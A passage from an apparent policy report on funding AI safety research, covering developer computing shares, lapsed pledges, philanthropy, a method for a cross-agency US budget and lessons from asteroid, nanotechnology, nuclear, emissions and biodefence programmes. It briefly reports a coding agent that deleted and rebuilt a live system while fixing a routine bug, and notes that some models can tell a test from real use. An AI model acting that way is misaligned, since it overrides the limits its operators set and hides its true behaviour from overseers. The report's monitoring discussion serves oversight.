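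Fairly ordinary changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether capability research or customers should give up computing for safety work. If capability research already takes more than 64% of computing, it should give up some of its share regardless of how much computing customers could use, because losing a percentage point delays it less when its share is larger. If its share is below 42%, customers should give up the computing even if they couldn't use more later. The answer also depends on how much customers value extra service. Safety work sometimes advances capabilities too, which makes it harder to set a good fixed rule for dividing the computing.

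Estimates of real developers' research shares fall on both sides of the 64% limit. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its computing spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 73% of computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that the money for extra safety work there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

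Gan also assumes that the developer has no aims of its own and that the regulator can see and enforce how the developer uses its computers. His model can help a regulator decide what to demand, but it does not predict what companies will choose.

### What developers disclose about their spending

No frontier developer appears to publish an audited figure for safety research. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish audited accounts, but they need not list safety research separately. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no total for safety spending, according to The Indian Express. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers.

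Anthropic has reported elsewhere that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of its research computing and 12% of the computing for research driven by AI. This is a partial measure, and Gan describes the 6% as based on best-effort labels for that week. Anthropic also manages its computing as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which would make the figure hard to audit.

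If research took between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, and 6% of that went to safety, the safety computing cost roughly $270 million to $400 million. That is at least 27 times what the US testing centre receives in a full year, and it excludes salaries. The estimate could be badly wrong if the July week was unusual or if Anthropic counts some work that mostly improves its products as safety.

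Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety research. It held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Computing power and skilled researchers are probably harder to spare, since moving either to safety slows development of the next model.

### Pledges and what became of them

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on superalignment, the control of AI systems much more capable than people. The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power at a company that was growing quickly. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been only 1.25% of its total four years later.

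OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had published no schedule or running total, so outsiders could not check how much the team received. Safety research continued elsewhere in the company, and the end of the team does not show that total spending on safety research fell.

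Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in the journal Science. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the proposal covers whole budgets and includes ethical use, while Anthropic measured only computing.

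Companies have mostly made other kinds of promises since. Gan points out that the accord six of them signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no amount of computing for safety research. Anthropic has agreed to let outside testers, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to working with governments on AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That work may be valuable, but most of it would fall outside AI safety research as defined here.

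In February 2026, OpenAI made a smaller but more relevant commitment of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a UK AISI-led fund for independent researchers. The recipients do not work for OpenAI, so they are freer to study questions that have no commercial value to the company.

### Philanthropic money

Charitable funders can pay for research that helps every developer, because they do not compete with any of them. The largest long-standing funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an AI Safety Fund. The amounts below come from the original announcements and cover different periods, so they cannot be added up.

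| Funder | Amount announced | What it is for | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million in a 2025 call | Technical safety research in 21 areas | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for 27 projects in 2025 | The basic science of AI safety | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million in 2023 | Independent research, especially on testing models | Four developers and several philanthropic donors |
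| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion in 2025, with no timetable | Health, and "AI resilience" | Its stake in OpenAI |

Coefficient Giving's call was unusually flexible, and applicants could ask for anything from credits for commercial models to the cost of starting a new research organisation. Schmidt Sciences' grants averaged about $370,000, and the researchers it funded could also get computing support from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. This kind of support pays for a small university team but not for training a large model. The AI Safety Fund's initial $10 million is about what Anthropic spent on computing every five hours in the first half of 2026.

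The OpenAI Foundation could change this. Spending 1% of its $25 billion on technical safety research each year would provide $250 million, more than six times Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. But the foundation did not say in its October 2025 announcement how it would divide the money between health and AI resilience. It also controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, so researchers it funded would be reporting bad news about their funder's main asset if they found a serious fault in an OpenAI model.

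Other funders have ties to the industry too. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. These ties carry a risk even if the donors don't steer research. If donors still hold such shares, a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink several charitable budgets at once.

Private funding for AI safety can disappear quickly. The FTX Future Fund had announced more than $100 million in grants for AI safety and other causes when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many of its commitments.

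### Work that neither group reliably funds

Maintaining a shared test is one of the easiest jobs for companies and private funders to neglect. A donor might pay a university to design the general method for testing whether an agent stays within its scope, and developers would probably adapt the method for their own products. But someone also has to keep updating the shared test as agents change, correcting mistakes and answering questions from regulators. That work brings few publications and no sales, and it has to continue after research grants end, which is usually after a few years.

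Monitoring AI systems after release has a similar problem. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitoring body, independent of the developers, to look for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. The body would, for example, study conversation logs that users share publicly and look for unexpected connections to outside computers. The paper describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that deleted and rebuilt a live system when asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Laboratory tests before release may not reveal failures that depend on where an agent is working.

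Bollinger and colleagues call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable step towards such monitoring, and think philanthropists could pay for it now. They relied on published research and 14 expert interviews, and did not compare monitoring with other uses of the money. Philanthropists could start the body, but keeping it funded is harder with so few donors.

Funding for expensive exploratory research is also hard to find. Companies have little reason to spend years on a method that might never improve a product, and most donors cannot afford experiments on the largest models. ARIA's £59 million (about $79 million) programme on mathematical guarantees is almost twice the size of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. Donors can pay for independent checks on developers' safety claims, but they can't make a company provide an unreleased model or allow the results to be published.

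The case for leaving much of the research to companies is still strong. They have the models, the computers and many of the best staff, and can apply a discovery directly to the next product. Government laboratories struggle to match their salaries. Some safety experiments require access to a model's internal workings, which developers usually keep secret.

The origins of recent research fields partly support this argument. Trout traces three fields to particular papers. OpenAI researchers led the work he credits with starting the close study of circuits inside neural networks. But two nonprofits produced the other papers. Redwood Research wrote the founding paper on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and METR wrote an early study of whether AI agents could copy themselves and acquire resources. Outsiders with modest budgets can start a field, even if companies are better equipped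 to develop it.

A developer is also not a neutral judge of its own product, even if it has the best equipment. An energy regulator would want someone other than the developer to decide whether 300 clean runs of the scope test were enough.

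## Counting the money: how to build a cross-agency budget

Nobody can say how much the US government spends on AI safety research, because agencies don't report it separately from other AI research. A cross-agency budget, which US officials call a crosscut, would put every agency's safety spending in a single table. If the table listed shared and sector-specific research separately, it could also help test whether divided mandates cause a shortage of shared research.

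### The procedure

Whoever compiles the budget has to define AI safety research before collecting any amounts, or each agency will use its own definition. Any definition leaves hard cases, such as explainable medical AI and the protection of model weights, so the compiler should publish a narrow total and a broad one, and list the items that only the broad one includes.

The next step is to sort programmes, rather than whole agencies, into those that are wholly, partly or not safety research, because an agency such as NSF funds all three kinds. The compiler can classify each programme by asking what would be left of it without its safety questions. A programme on detecting deceptive models would have nothing left, so it is wholly safety research. A programme on faster chips would lose nothing, so it is not safety research. A general machine learning programme would lose a few grants, so it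 counts in part. The compiler should also mark whether each programme serves one sector or many.

Each partial programme then needs an estimate of the share of its spending that goes to safety. Adding up the relevant grants is the most accurate method, but if the programme has thousands of grants, staff can read a random sample. If 8 of 200 sampled grants concern safety, and the grants are of similar size, the estimate is 4%. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and the table should give that range. Asking a programme manager to guess would be quicker, but nobody could check the answer.

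Agencies also pay each other for research, and both may report the same dollars. To avoid counting them twice, the compiler can count the money under the agency Congress gave it to and subtract it from the receiving agency's total. A second column can show which agency did the work.

The compiler should list sums requested, appropriated and spent in separate columns, and publish the method, the rulings on hard cases and the share for each programme. If the definition changes, the compiler should recalculate earlier years, or readers will mistake the change for growth.

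### An invented example

Three hypothetical agencies report their spending for the same year. Agency A reports $20 million of safety research, including $5 million that it passed to Agency B. Agency B reports $15 million, including the same $5 million. Agency C reports $100 million of general AI research, 4% of which concerns safety.

| Agency | Reported ($ million) | Received from another agency ($ million) | Safety share | Counted ($ million) |
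|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 100% | 10 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 4% | 4 |
| Total | 135 | 5 | | 34 |

Each agency contributes *s*(*R* − *T*) to the total, where *R* is the amount it reports, *T* is the amount it received from other agencies in the table, and *s* is its safety share. The naive total of $135 million is almost four times the corrected total of $34 million. Of the $101 million difference, $96 million comes from Agency C's general AI research and only $5 million from the transfer. If Agency C's safety share were between 2% and 8%, the corrected total would be between $32 million and $38 million. If its share were unknown, the total should be reported as "at least $30 million".

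### How the United States compiles such tables

The US government already publishes a cross-agency budget for computing research. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates agencies' work, and a 1991 law requires a yearly report to Congress. Agencies sort their own spending into 12 categories, including AI. NITRD says the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also requires consistent reporting of AI research.

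The National Science and Technology Council's latest *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) separates research that is mainly about AI from the AI part of research in other categories, such as robotics and data management. For 2025, the first amount was $2,357 million and the second $1,834 million, about $4.2 billion in total. The second amount is already included in the other categories, so adding it to NITRD's overall total would count it twice.

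NITRD appears never to have listed AI safety separately. The 2026 edition describes interpretability and controllability as research areas but gives no amount for them. The subject is large enough for its own table. The same edition has one for advanced wireless research, for which agencies requested $174 million in 2026. The previous edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), had one for the National AI Research Institutes, for which agencies requested only $72 million.

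The US Global Change Research Program, which covers climate and other changes in the global environment, has published a similar table for decades, though it has never had a reason to include AI safety. The 1990 law that established the programme requires agencies to list the parts of their budget requests that contribute to it, and to say whether each contributes directly or indirectly. This distinction is close to the one between wholly and partly relevant research.

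### What goes wrong

GAO has twice criticised the White House budget office's wider climate tables, which include the programme's research. In 2005 it found that the office had changed the tables' format and contents without explaining why, which made years hard to compare. In 2018 it found that the six agencies it examined had the same problem as the invented Agency C. Of the money they reported, 94% went to programmes that touched on climate change but were not dedicated to it, such as nuclear energy research.

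In 2010, the president's council of science advisers found much the same thing when it reviewed NITRD. It concluded that much of the reported money paid for computers and software used in other sciences, so the country was investing far less in computing research than the total suggested. The law requires an independent review every three years, and presidents have assigned it to the council since 2005 (PCAST, 2024).

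The two latest editions also give different totals for AI research in the 2024 financial year. The 2024 edition put it at about $3.0 billion, while the amounts in the 2026 edition add up to $3.9 billion. Part of the increase comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research. Its total for large-scale data research barely changed between editions, but the share it counted as AI rose from 30% to 40%. This added $136 million to the government's reported spending on AI research, possibly without any change in the research itself.

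In the 2026 edition, NIH uses nearly the same percentages for all three years, so it probably applies fixed shares instead of counting AI projects each year. If so, and Congress cut NIH's data research by a tenth, the table would show a tenth less AI research in that category, even if every AI project continued.

Supplementary funds can also be listed under different years in different editions. The 2024 edition lists $47.5 million of supplementary AI funds for the FDA under 2023, and the 2026 edition lists the same amount under 2024. A reader who took the 2023 figure from the 2024 edition and the 2024 figure from the 2026 edition would probably count the money twice.

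The National Science and Technology Council published its 2026 edition a year after the budget request it describes, and months after Congress had passed most of that year's spending bills. The apparent one-third fall in AI research funding, from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $2.8 billion in 2026, compares an amount based on what Congress provided with one that the President only requested. The column headed "actual" shows budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money, rather than spending. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that wants more federal AI research, had already complained of these problems. It blamed the lack of "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" and added that stopgap budgets make the money harder to follow.

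### Applying the procedure to the US figures

The table below uses NITRD's amounts for 2025, including the AI part of other categories. A dash means nobody has published a usable amount for safety.

| Agency | All AI research ($ million) | Identifiable safety research ($ million) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 55.5 | 10 | The safety share outside the testing centre |
| NSF | 890.1 | – | The safety share of its grants |
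| DARPA | 323.9 | – | Amounts for each programme |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 530.6 | – | Amounts for each programme, and all NSA spending |
| Energy Department | 645.7 | – | Amounts for model testing and reliability |
| NIH | 1,264.9 | – | A count of actual AI projects |
| FDA | 38.3 | – | The safety share |
| Homeland Security | 41.6 | – | The safety share, and all CISA spending |
| Other agencies | 400.7 | – | Almost everything, including NHTSA |
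| Total | 4,191.3 | At least 10 | |

The only identifiable amount is the testing centre's $10 million, about a quarter of 1% of all reported AI research spending. That is a minimum, and the true amount is almost certainly much larger. NITRD's spending figures leave out three of the ten bodies mapped earlier (the NSA, CISA and NHTSA).

Some published amounts are almost specific enough to fill a cell in the budget. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency requested an extra $30 million in 2025, mainly for computing systems to test AI models for, among other things, dangers to critical infrastructure. It received $79.9 million for AI that year, but the total doesn't show whether the testing received the money requested for it. DARPA's AI request for 2025 fell by $32.8 million because five programmes were ending. At least two of them were safety research, including the one on inputs designed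 to fool a model, but DARPA did not give an amount for each programme.

Requests and appropriations have to stay in separate columns. NIST, for example, requested $84.8 million for research mainly about AI in 2025 and received $47.1 million. Counting the request as spending would have overstated the amount by 80%.

For at least one shared programme, agencies have published the payment figures needed to remove double counting. In 2023, other agencies contributed $54.1 million of the $118.5 million for the National AI Research Institutes, which NSF leads. If NSF had reported the whole sum and its partners had also reported their contributions, the total would have been $172.6 million.

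Information that agencies already collect could fill many of the empty cells. An appendix to the 2024 edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), lists AI programmes by agency and purpose, but without amounts. The main document gives amounts but names few programmes, so someone would have to combine the two. They would also need to read the programme descriptions, because the headings are unreliable. For example, the government's AI Safety Institute, as the testing centre was then called, is listed under "ethical, legal, and societal implications", while an Air Force project on safe autonomous spacecraft is under fundamental research.

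### Counting papers instead

Estimates of safety's share of AI publications are easier to find than estimates of its share of spending. The newest, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences because the third had not yet taken place.

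The definition covers risks from advanced AI and from systems that do not behave as intended. It includes interpretability, training for alignment and defences against attack, but puts fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate classes. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the safety papers, and adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, accounts for 298. Without these two topics, the overall share would be about 2.5%. The count also leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

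An older count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2% of AI research. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), the count covered AI publications of all kinds from 2017 to 2022 and included work on ethics. The difference between the two counts therefore doesn't measure growth, though the conference data do show growth, because they apply one definition to every year.

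Multiplying one of these shares by the government's spending does not give a good estimate. Two per cent of $4.2 billion is $84 million and 8.3% is $348 million, so the choice of count changes the answer fourfold. Companies also write many of the conference papers, while almost a third of the federal money goes through NIH, mostly for medical research. And a paper on the statistics of agent testing might take a few months of one person's time, while a realistic copy of a company's network could cost millions and produce one paper.

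### Does a published total move money?

A budget official might object, with some reason, that a table doesn't change what the government spends. A national commission on AI recommended in 2021 that the government raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year. NITRD's totals made the gap easy to see, but SCSP found three years later that spending was still only about $3 billion.

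Comparisons of safety budgets have had little visible effect either. In September 2024 Representative Haley Stevens told a House committee that the United States was spending too little on its AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) supported her with a table in which the US institute had less money than those of Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU. Congress still left the institute's funding at about $10 million a year, and when NIST later asked for more, it cited the White House's AI plan rather than these comparisons.

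A long-running budget table doesn't protect a programme from a hostile government. The Global Change Research Program had published its budget for more than 30 years when the Trump administration ended the contract that provided much of its staff support in April 2025.

Research on Alzheimer's disease is the best counterexample. NIH publishes what it spends on each major disease, and campaigners used the figures to argue that Alzheimer's received too little. In 2014 Congress also required NIH to estimate each year how much money Alzheimer's research would need, in a document that the health secretary could comment on but not change. Funding rose from about $630 million in 2015 to more than $3.5 billion in 2023. The published figures don't explain the whole increase, because the campaigners were also well organised and millions of voters had relatives with the disease.

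Alzheimer's campaigners could also compare NIH's spending with an estimate of what was needed, and one subcommittee could provide the difference. A total for AI safety research would have neither advantage. Even a legislator convinced by the table would have to persuade several subcommittees, or get Congress to put the shared research in one agency's budget.

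## What happened in other fields when research was given an owner

The US government has previously had to decide who should do shared safety research. Congress set NASA a target for finding dangerous asteroids, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a research office, and left nanotechnology safety to a committee. The Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly pay for research on exhaust fumes, and successive administrations have tried to put somebody in charge of biodefence. The results were mixed, and funding sometimes grew even where nobody owned the research.

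### Asteroids

Until the 1990s, no US agency had the job of looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth. NASA began holding workshops in 1992 and estimated that a survey could find most objects wider than a kilometre within ten years. A House committee asked for such a survey in 1994, and NASA opened a small programme office in 1998. By 2014, astronomers had found about 95% of these objects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). For much of that time the programme had only $4 million a year.

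Congress set a harder target in the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2005*, which required NASA to look for asteroids and comets at least 140 metres across, with the goal of cataloguing 90% of them within 15 years (U.S. Code, 2018). NASA estimates that an object of that size hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years, with the energy of about 150 million tons of TNT.

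Nobody requested or appropriated new money for the target, according to Universe Today's *NASA Doesn't Receive Enough Money for Mandated Asteroid Search*. The programme's budget was still about $4 million in 2009, nearly four years after the law passed.

| Financial year | Budget ($ million) | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2009 | About 4 a year | Congress set the 140-metre target in December 2005 |
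| 2011 to 2013 | About 20 a year | A 2010 review warned that NASA would miss the target |
| 2014 | 40 | A meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 |
| 2016 | 50 | NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office |
| 2019 | About 150 | NASA was building a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid |

The Chelyabinsk meteor injured more than 1,000 people, and the shock probably helped double the budget in 2014, but it can't explain the earlier fivefold rise. In its 2010 review, the National Research Council blamed NASA's slow progress on a lack of resources. The Obama administration also wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, which gave NASA another reason to look for asteroids.

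The programme's management had not grown with its budget. The inspector general found that one executive at headquarters ran the whole programme with no staff of his own, though he thought he needed at least four to six. In 2013 he oversaw 64 grants, purchase orders and contract orders. He both recommended which proposals to fund and monitored the recipients, which increased the risk of error and fraud, although the auditors found no cases of either. NASA awarded $6.5 million over five years to a survey team that had retired its main telescope. The programme had no plan with costs and milestones, so its managers could not say how much money it needed.

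It was even less clear who would act if astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth. In the *NASA Authorization Act of 2008*, Congress told the White House science office to recommend one or more agencies for that job. Six years later, the inspector general found that NASA still had no formal procedure for alerting the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

NASA accepted the inspector general's recommendations and opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. In a deflection test in September 2022, the office's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

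The survey did less well. Dark asteroids are hard to find with ground telescopes, so astronomers wanted an infrared telescope in space. From 2006 their proposal had to compete with ordinary science missions, and NASA did not commit to building it until 2019. In 2022 NASA proposed cutting the telescope's yearly budget by more than two-thirds and delaying its launch by two years, partly to pay for other planetary missions. Congress restored some of the money. This fits Biber's account of agencies with several goals, since the survey was a small part of NASA's work and other missions had more scientists waiting for them.

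In 2022, Congress recorded in a note to *51 U.S.C. Chapter 709* that NASA had missed the target. Astronomers had found roughly 40% of the expected number of 140-metre objects, up from about 10% in the inspector general's 2014 estimate. Both percentages depend on how many asteroids astronomers think remain undiscovered.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials measured in billionths of a metre. They can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, which makes them useful in products such as sunscreens and electronics but may also make them toxic in unexpected ways. Workers can inhale them, consumers can put them on their skin, and factories can release them into rivers, so the risks concern many agencies.

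The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across agencies, and Congress wrote it into law in 2003. The initiative does not fund research itself. The National Academies Press' *The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the Genesis of the Environmental, Health, and Safety Strategy* explains that the initiative's budget is the sum of what its members spend. A working group of 18 agencies and two White House offices handled safety, but it had no money and no authority over its members.

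The working group identified 75 research needs in 2006, narrowed the list to 25 the next year, and published a strategy in 2008. But each agency continued to choose and pay for its own projects.

The agencies expected to spend $58.6 million on safety in 2008, or 3.9% of their $1.49 billion nanotechnology research budget. The Defense and Energy departments had half of that budget and put less than 1% of their share into safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the institute for workplace safety had only about 1% of the budget and spent nearly all of it on safety. NSF, a general science funder with no special responsibility for protecting people from nanomaterials, paid for half of the safety research. Most of the money was therefore with agencies that had other priorities, though NSF made up for part of the resulting shortfall in safety research.

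In April 2008 the physicist Andrew Maynard told the House science committee that at least 10% of the nanotechnology research budget, or about $149 million, should go to safety. Maynard (2008) also wanted a coordinator with enough money and authority to influence how agencies allocated their funds.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the strategy later that year and found "no single organization or person that will be held accountable" for its results, NBC Los Angeles reported. In its *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), the initiative's National Nanotechnology Coordination Office thanked the council but asked for factual corrections.

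Even the amount spent on safety was uncertain. GAO found in 2008 that many of the projects it questioned were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, rather than about its dangers. The reported total also left out some relevant research, so it's hard to tell whether it was too high or too low.

The council wrote a research strategy in 2012 with 20 indicators of progress, and checked them the following year. Kramer (2013), in *Wanted*, reported that the United States and the EU had made substantial progress on only one, detecting and tracking nanomaterials in simple, well-understood surroundings. One year is a short time to judge research, and the council rated progress by its members' consensus. Still, the ratings were especially poor for organisation, and none of the indicators for putting the strategy into practice earned the top rating.

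The National Research Council's *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2013) describes a problem similar to the missing test for AI agents. Laboratories need shared reference materials, or carefully characterised samples, to compare their results. But the field had no process for deciding which to develop first, so most researchers used whatever was commonly available. Toxicity data accumulated, but scientists could not use much of it to predict risks with any confidence.

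The council suggested putting one agency with a safety mission in charge of this research across the government or creating a new body to do it, but Congress did neither.

Yet funding for nanotechnology safety research grew even though the research had no owner. Agencies reported spending about $38 million in 2006 and $90 million in 2010, and the council noted a corresponding increase in published papers. GAO later reviewed the work and found that the agencies had collaborated extensively, though it doubted the quality of their funding data. Public interest in nanotechnology was high at the time, and several agencies wanted to show that they were dealing with its risks. The committee structure may also have helped, because it gave officials a reason to compare their work.

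The initiative also had to promote nanotechnology while overseeing research that might discourage people from buying it. The council thought this conflict explained why safety received so little money, but accepted that separating the two roles fully might require a change in the law.

### Nuclear power

Congress had made such a change for nuclear power in 1974. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors. In the early 1970s, its reactor development division was working on a new kind of reactor and also controlled most of the safety research on existing ones. The commission's licensing staff wanted more evidence about whether emergency cooling systems would work, but depended on that division to pay for the tests.

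The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It moved research on energy sources to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The act also created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the new regulator, whose director the commissioners appoint. The office can do or buy any research that the commissioners consider necessary for licensing.

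The regulator's research office had few large laboratories, while the energy agency had test reactors and the people who ran them. The law therefore also requires every other federal agency to provide research services at the regulator's request and expense, cooperate in setting priorities for that work, and give the regulator physical access to its facilities. No US law gives CAISSI anything similar.

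The new office started with a large body of research from the old commission. Its best-known early publication was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which tried to estimate the chance of many accidents. Licensing had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

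The regulator owned the research but had made little use of this finding before the accident at Three Mile Island. This was partly because outside reviewers had criticised how the study handled uncertainty, and the commissioners had withdrawn their support for its summary two months before the accident. Afterwards, the regulator spent more on research into severe accidents and human error, but by the late 1990s its total research budget had fallen to less than half its early-1980s peak.

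Since 1990, companies with nuclear licences have paid for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work. A 2019 law requires the commission to recover approximately 100% of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities. Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) put the proposed 2026 budget at $971.5 million, with just over $152 million excluded, leaving about $820 million, or 84%, to recover. The commission revises the fees every year, and its congressional affairs director notified Congress of the final 2026 rule in June (Dacus, 2026).

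The exclusions include university research and work on rules for advanced reactors. This makes sense because a company that operates an old reactor has little reason to pay for research that will help a future competitor. A fee on AI developers would similarly raise the question of whether current companies should pay for exploratory safety research that benefits companies that don't exist yet.

Even with fees, Congress must still appropriate the regulator's budget each year, and the fees then repay the Treasury. Fees reduce the cost to taxpayers, which makes the budget easier to defend, but they also give the companies that pay them a reason to lobby for a smaller budget. In its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requests about $892 million for 2027, roughly 8% less than the amount used for the 2026 fee proposal. Both figures cover the whole agency,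 so they don't show what will happen to research.

### Vehicle emissions

The Health Effects Institute is a nonprofit that studies how air pollution affects health. Before it existed, the EPA regulated exhaust fumes and carmakers did their own studies, and each side had reasons to distrust the other's results. This mattered more after 1977, when Congress required manufacturers to show that new emission controls would not themselves create an unreasonable health risk. The EPA and the manufacturers founded the institute in 1980 and have each paid half of its core budget of roughly $10 million a year, which is about what the US government spends on its AI testing centre.

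Several rules keep the sponsors from influencing the results. Sponsors can suggest topics, but a committee of independent scientists chooses the projects through open competition and oversees the work. A separate committee that had no part in choosing the project reviews the final report. The institute then publishes the study and the review together, whatever the result, and does not recommend any regulation. Its board is made up of people both sides can accept, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

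The institute's most useful work may have been checking research it hadn't funded. In the 1990s, two large American studies found that people in cities with more fine particles in the air died earlier. The EPA used the studies to justify strict new limits in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the Harvard researchers who ran one of the studies had promised participants confidentiality. They instead let a team chosen by the institute examine the data. In 2000, after about three years, the team reported that it had reproduced the original results and that they mostly held up under other statistical methods.

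The institute has also had to correct its own work. In 2002, researchers it funded found that a statistical program's default settings had distorted their estimates of how many deaths followed days with high pollution. For a given increase in particles, the estimated rise in deaths fell from 0.41% to 0.27%. The institute published the revised results the next year, along with a review by a special panel.

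The National Research Council recommended the institute as a model for nanotechnology in 2013. It said a similar partnership would need independent governance, shared funding, agreed goals, open results and a way to protect companies' secrets, but found little or no progress towards one. Manufacturers of nanomaterials were much more varied than carmakers, and no single law gave all of them a reason to pay.

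Joint funding has limits too. If either the EPA or the manufacturers stopped paying, the institute would lose half of its core money, and its budget would probably shrink unless it found other sponsors. It also had neither the job nor the power to check whether companies obeyed the rules. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. University researchers working for another nonprofit discovered the higher emissions by measuring cars on the road. The case matters for AI because some models can also distinguish a test from real use.

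### Biodefence

Biodefence covers protection against biological attacks and, in most recent plans, natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion a year to several billion. The health, defence, agriculture and homeland security departments all received some of it.

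In 2015, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense reported in *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* that the United States had no central leader for biodefence. The panel, a private group led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, recommended that the vice president take charge and that the White House prepare a single biodefence budget.

Congress responded in December 2016 by requiring four departments to write a joint strategy. The first Trump administration published it in September 2018 and made the health secretary chair of a steering committee. GAO reviewed the arrangement in February 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading, and found that the agencies had not clearly set out how they would make joint decisions or who was responsible for what. The committee could identify a gap, but its chair could not make another department pay to fill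 it.

After the pandemic began, Congress also tried to fix the budget. A December 2021 law requires the White House budget office to analyse biodefence spending across all agencies each year and prepare an integrated budget. This should make gaps easier to see, but separate subcommittees still provide the money. In 2022 the Biden administration asked for $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, but Congress did not provide it. That October the administration published another strategy and moved the lead from the health department to the White House.

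Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness two months later. It opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general. In 2025 the second Trump administration left the office with a legal duty but hardly any staff. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work on the National Security Council staff, resigned that July.

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force took on AI risks in biosecurity, with no known research budget. Eleven years after the 2015 panel, the government had added strategies, committees and offices, but it still had no official who controlled biodefence money across the departments.

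One part of biodefence does have a clearer owner. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments for threats such as anthrax and smallpox. These products have few ordinary customers, so companies would rarely develop them on their own. The authority has its own budget line and has supported dozens of products that regulators later approved. Political leaders can still redirect such a body. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended 22 of its vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, because he doubted the technology they used.

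### The cases compared

| Case | Responsible before | What changed | Money | Output | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
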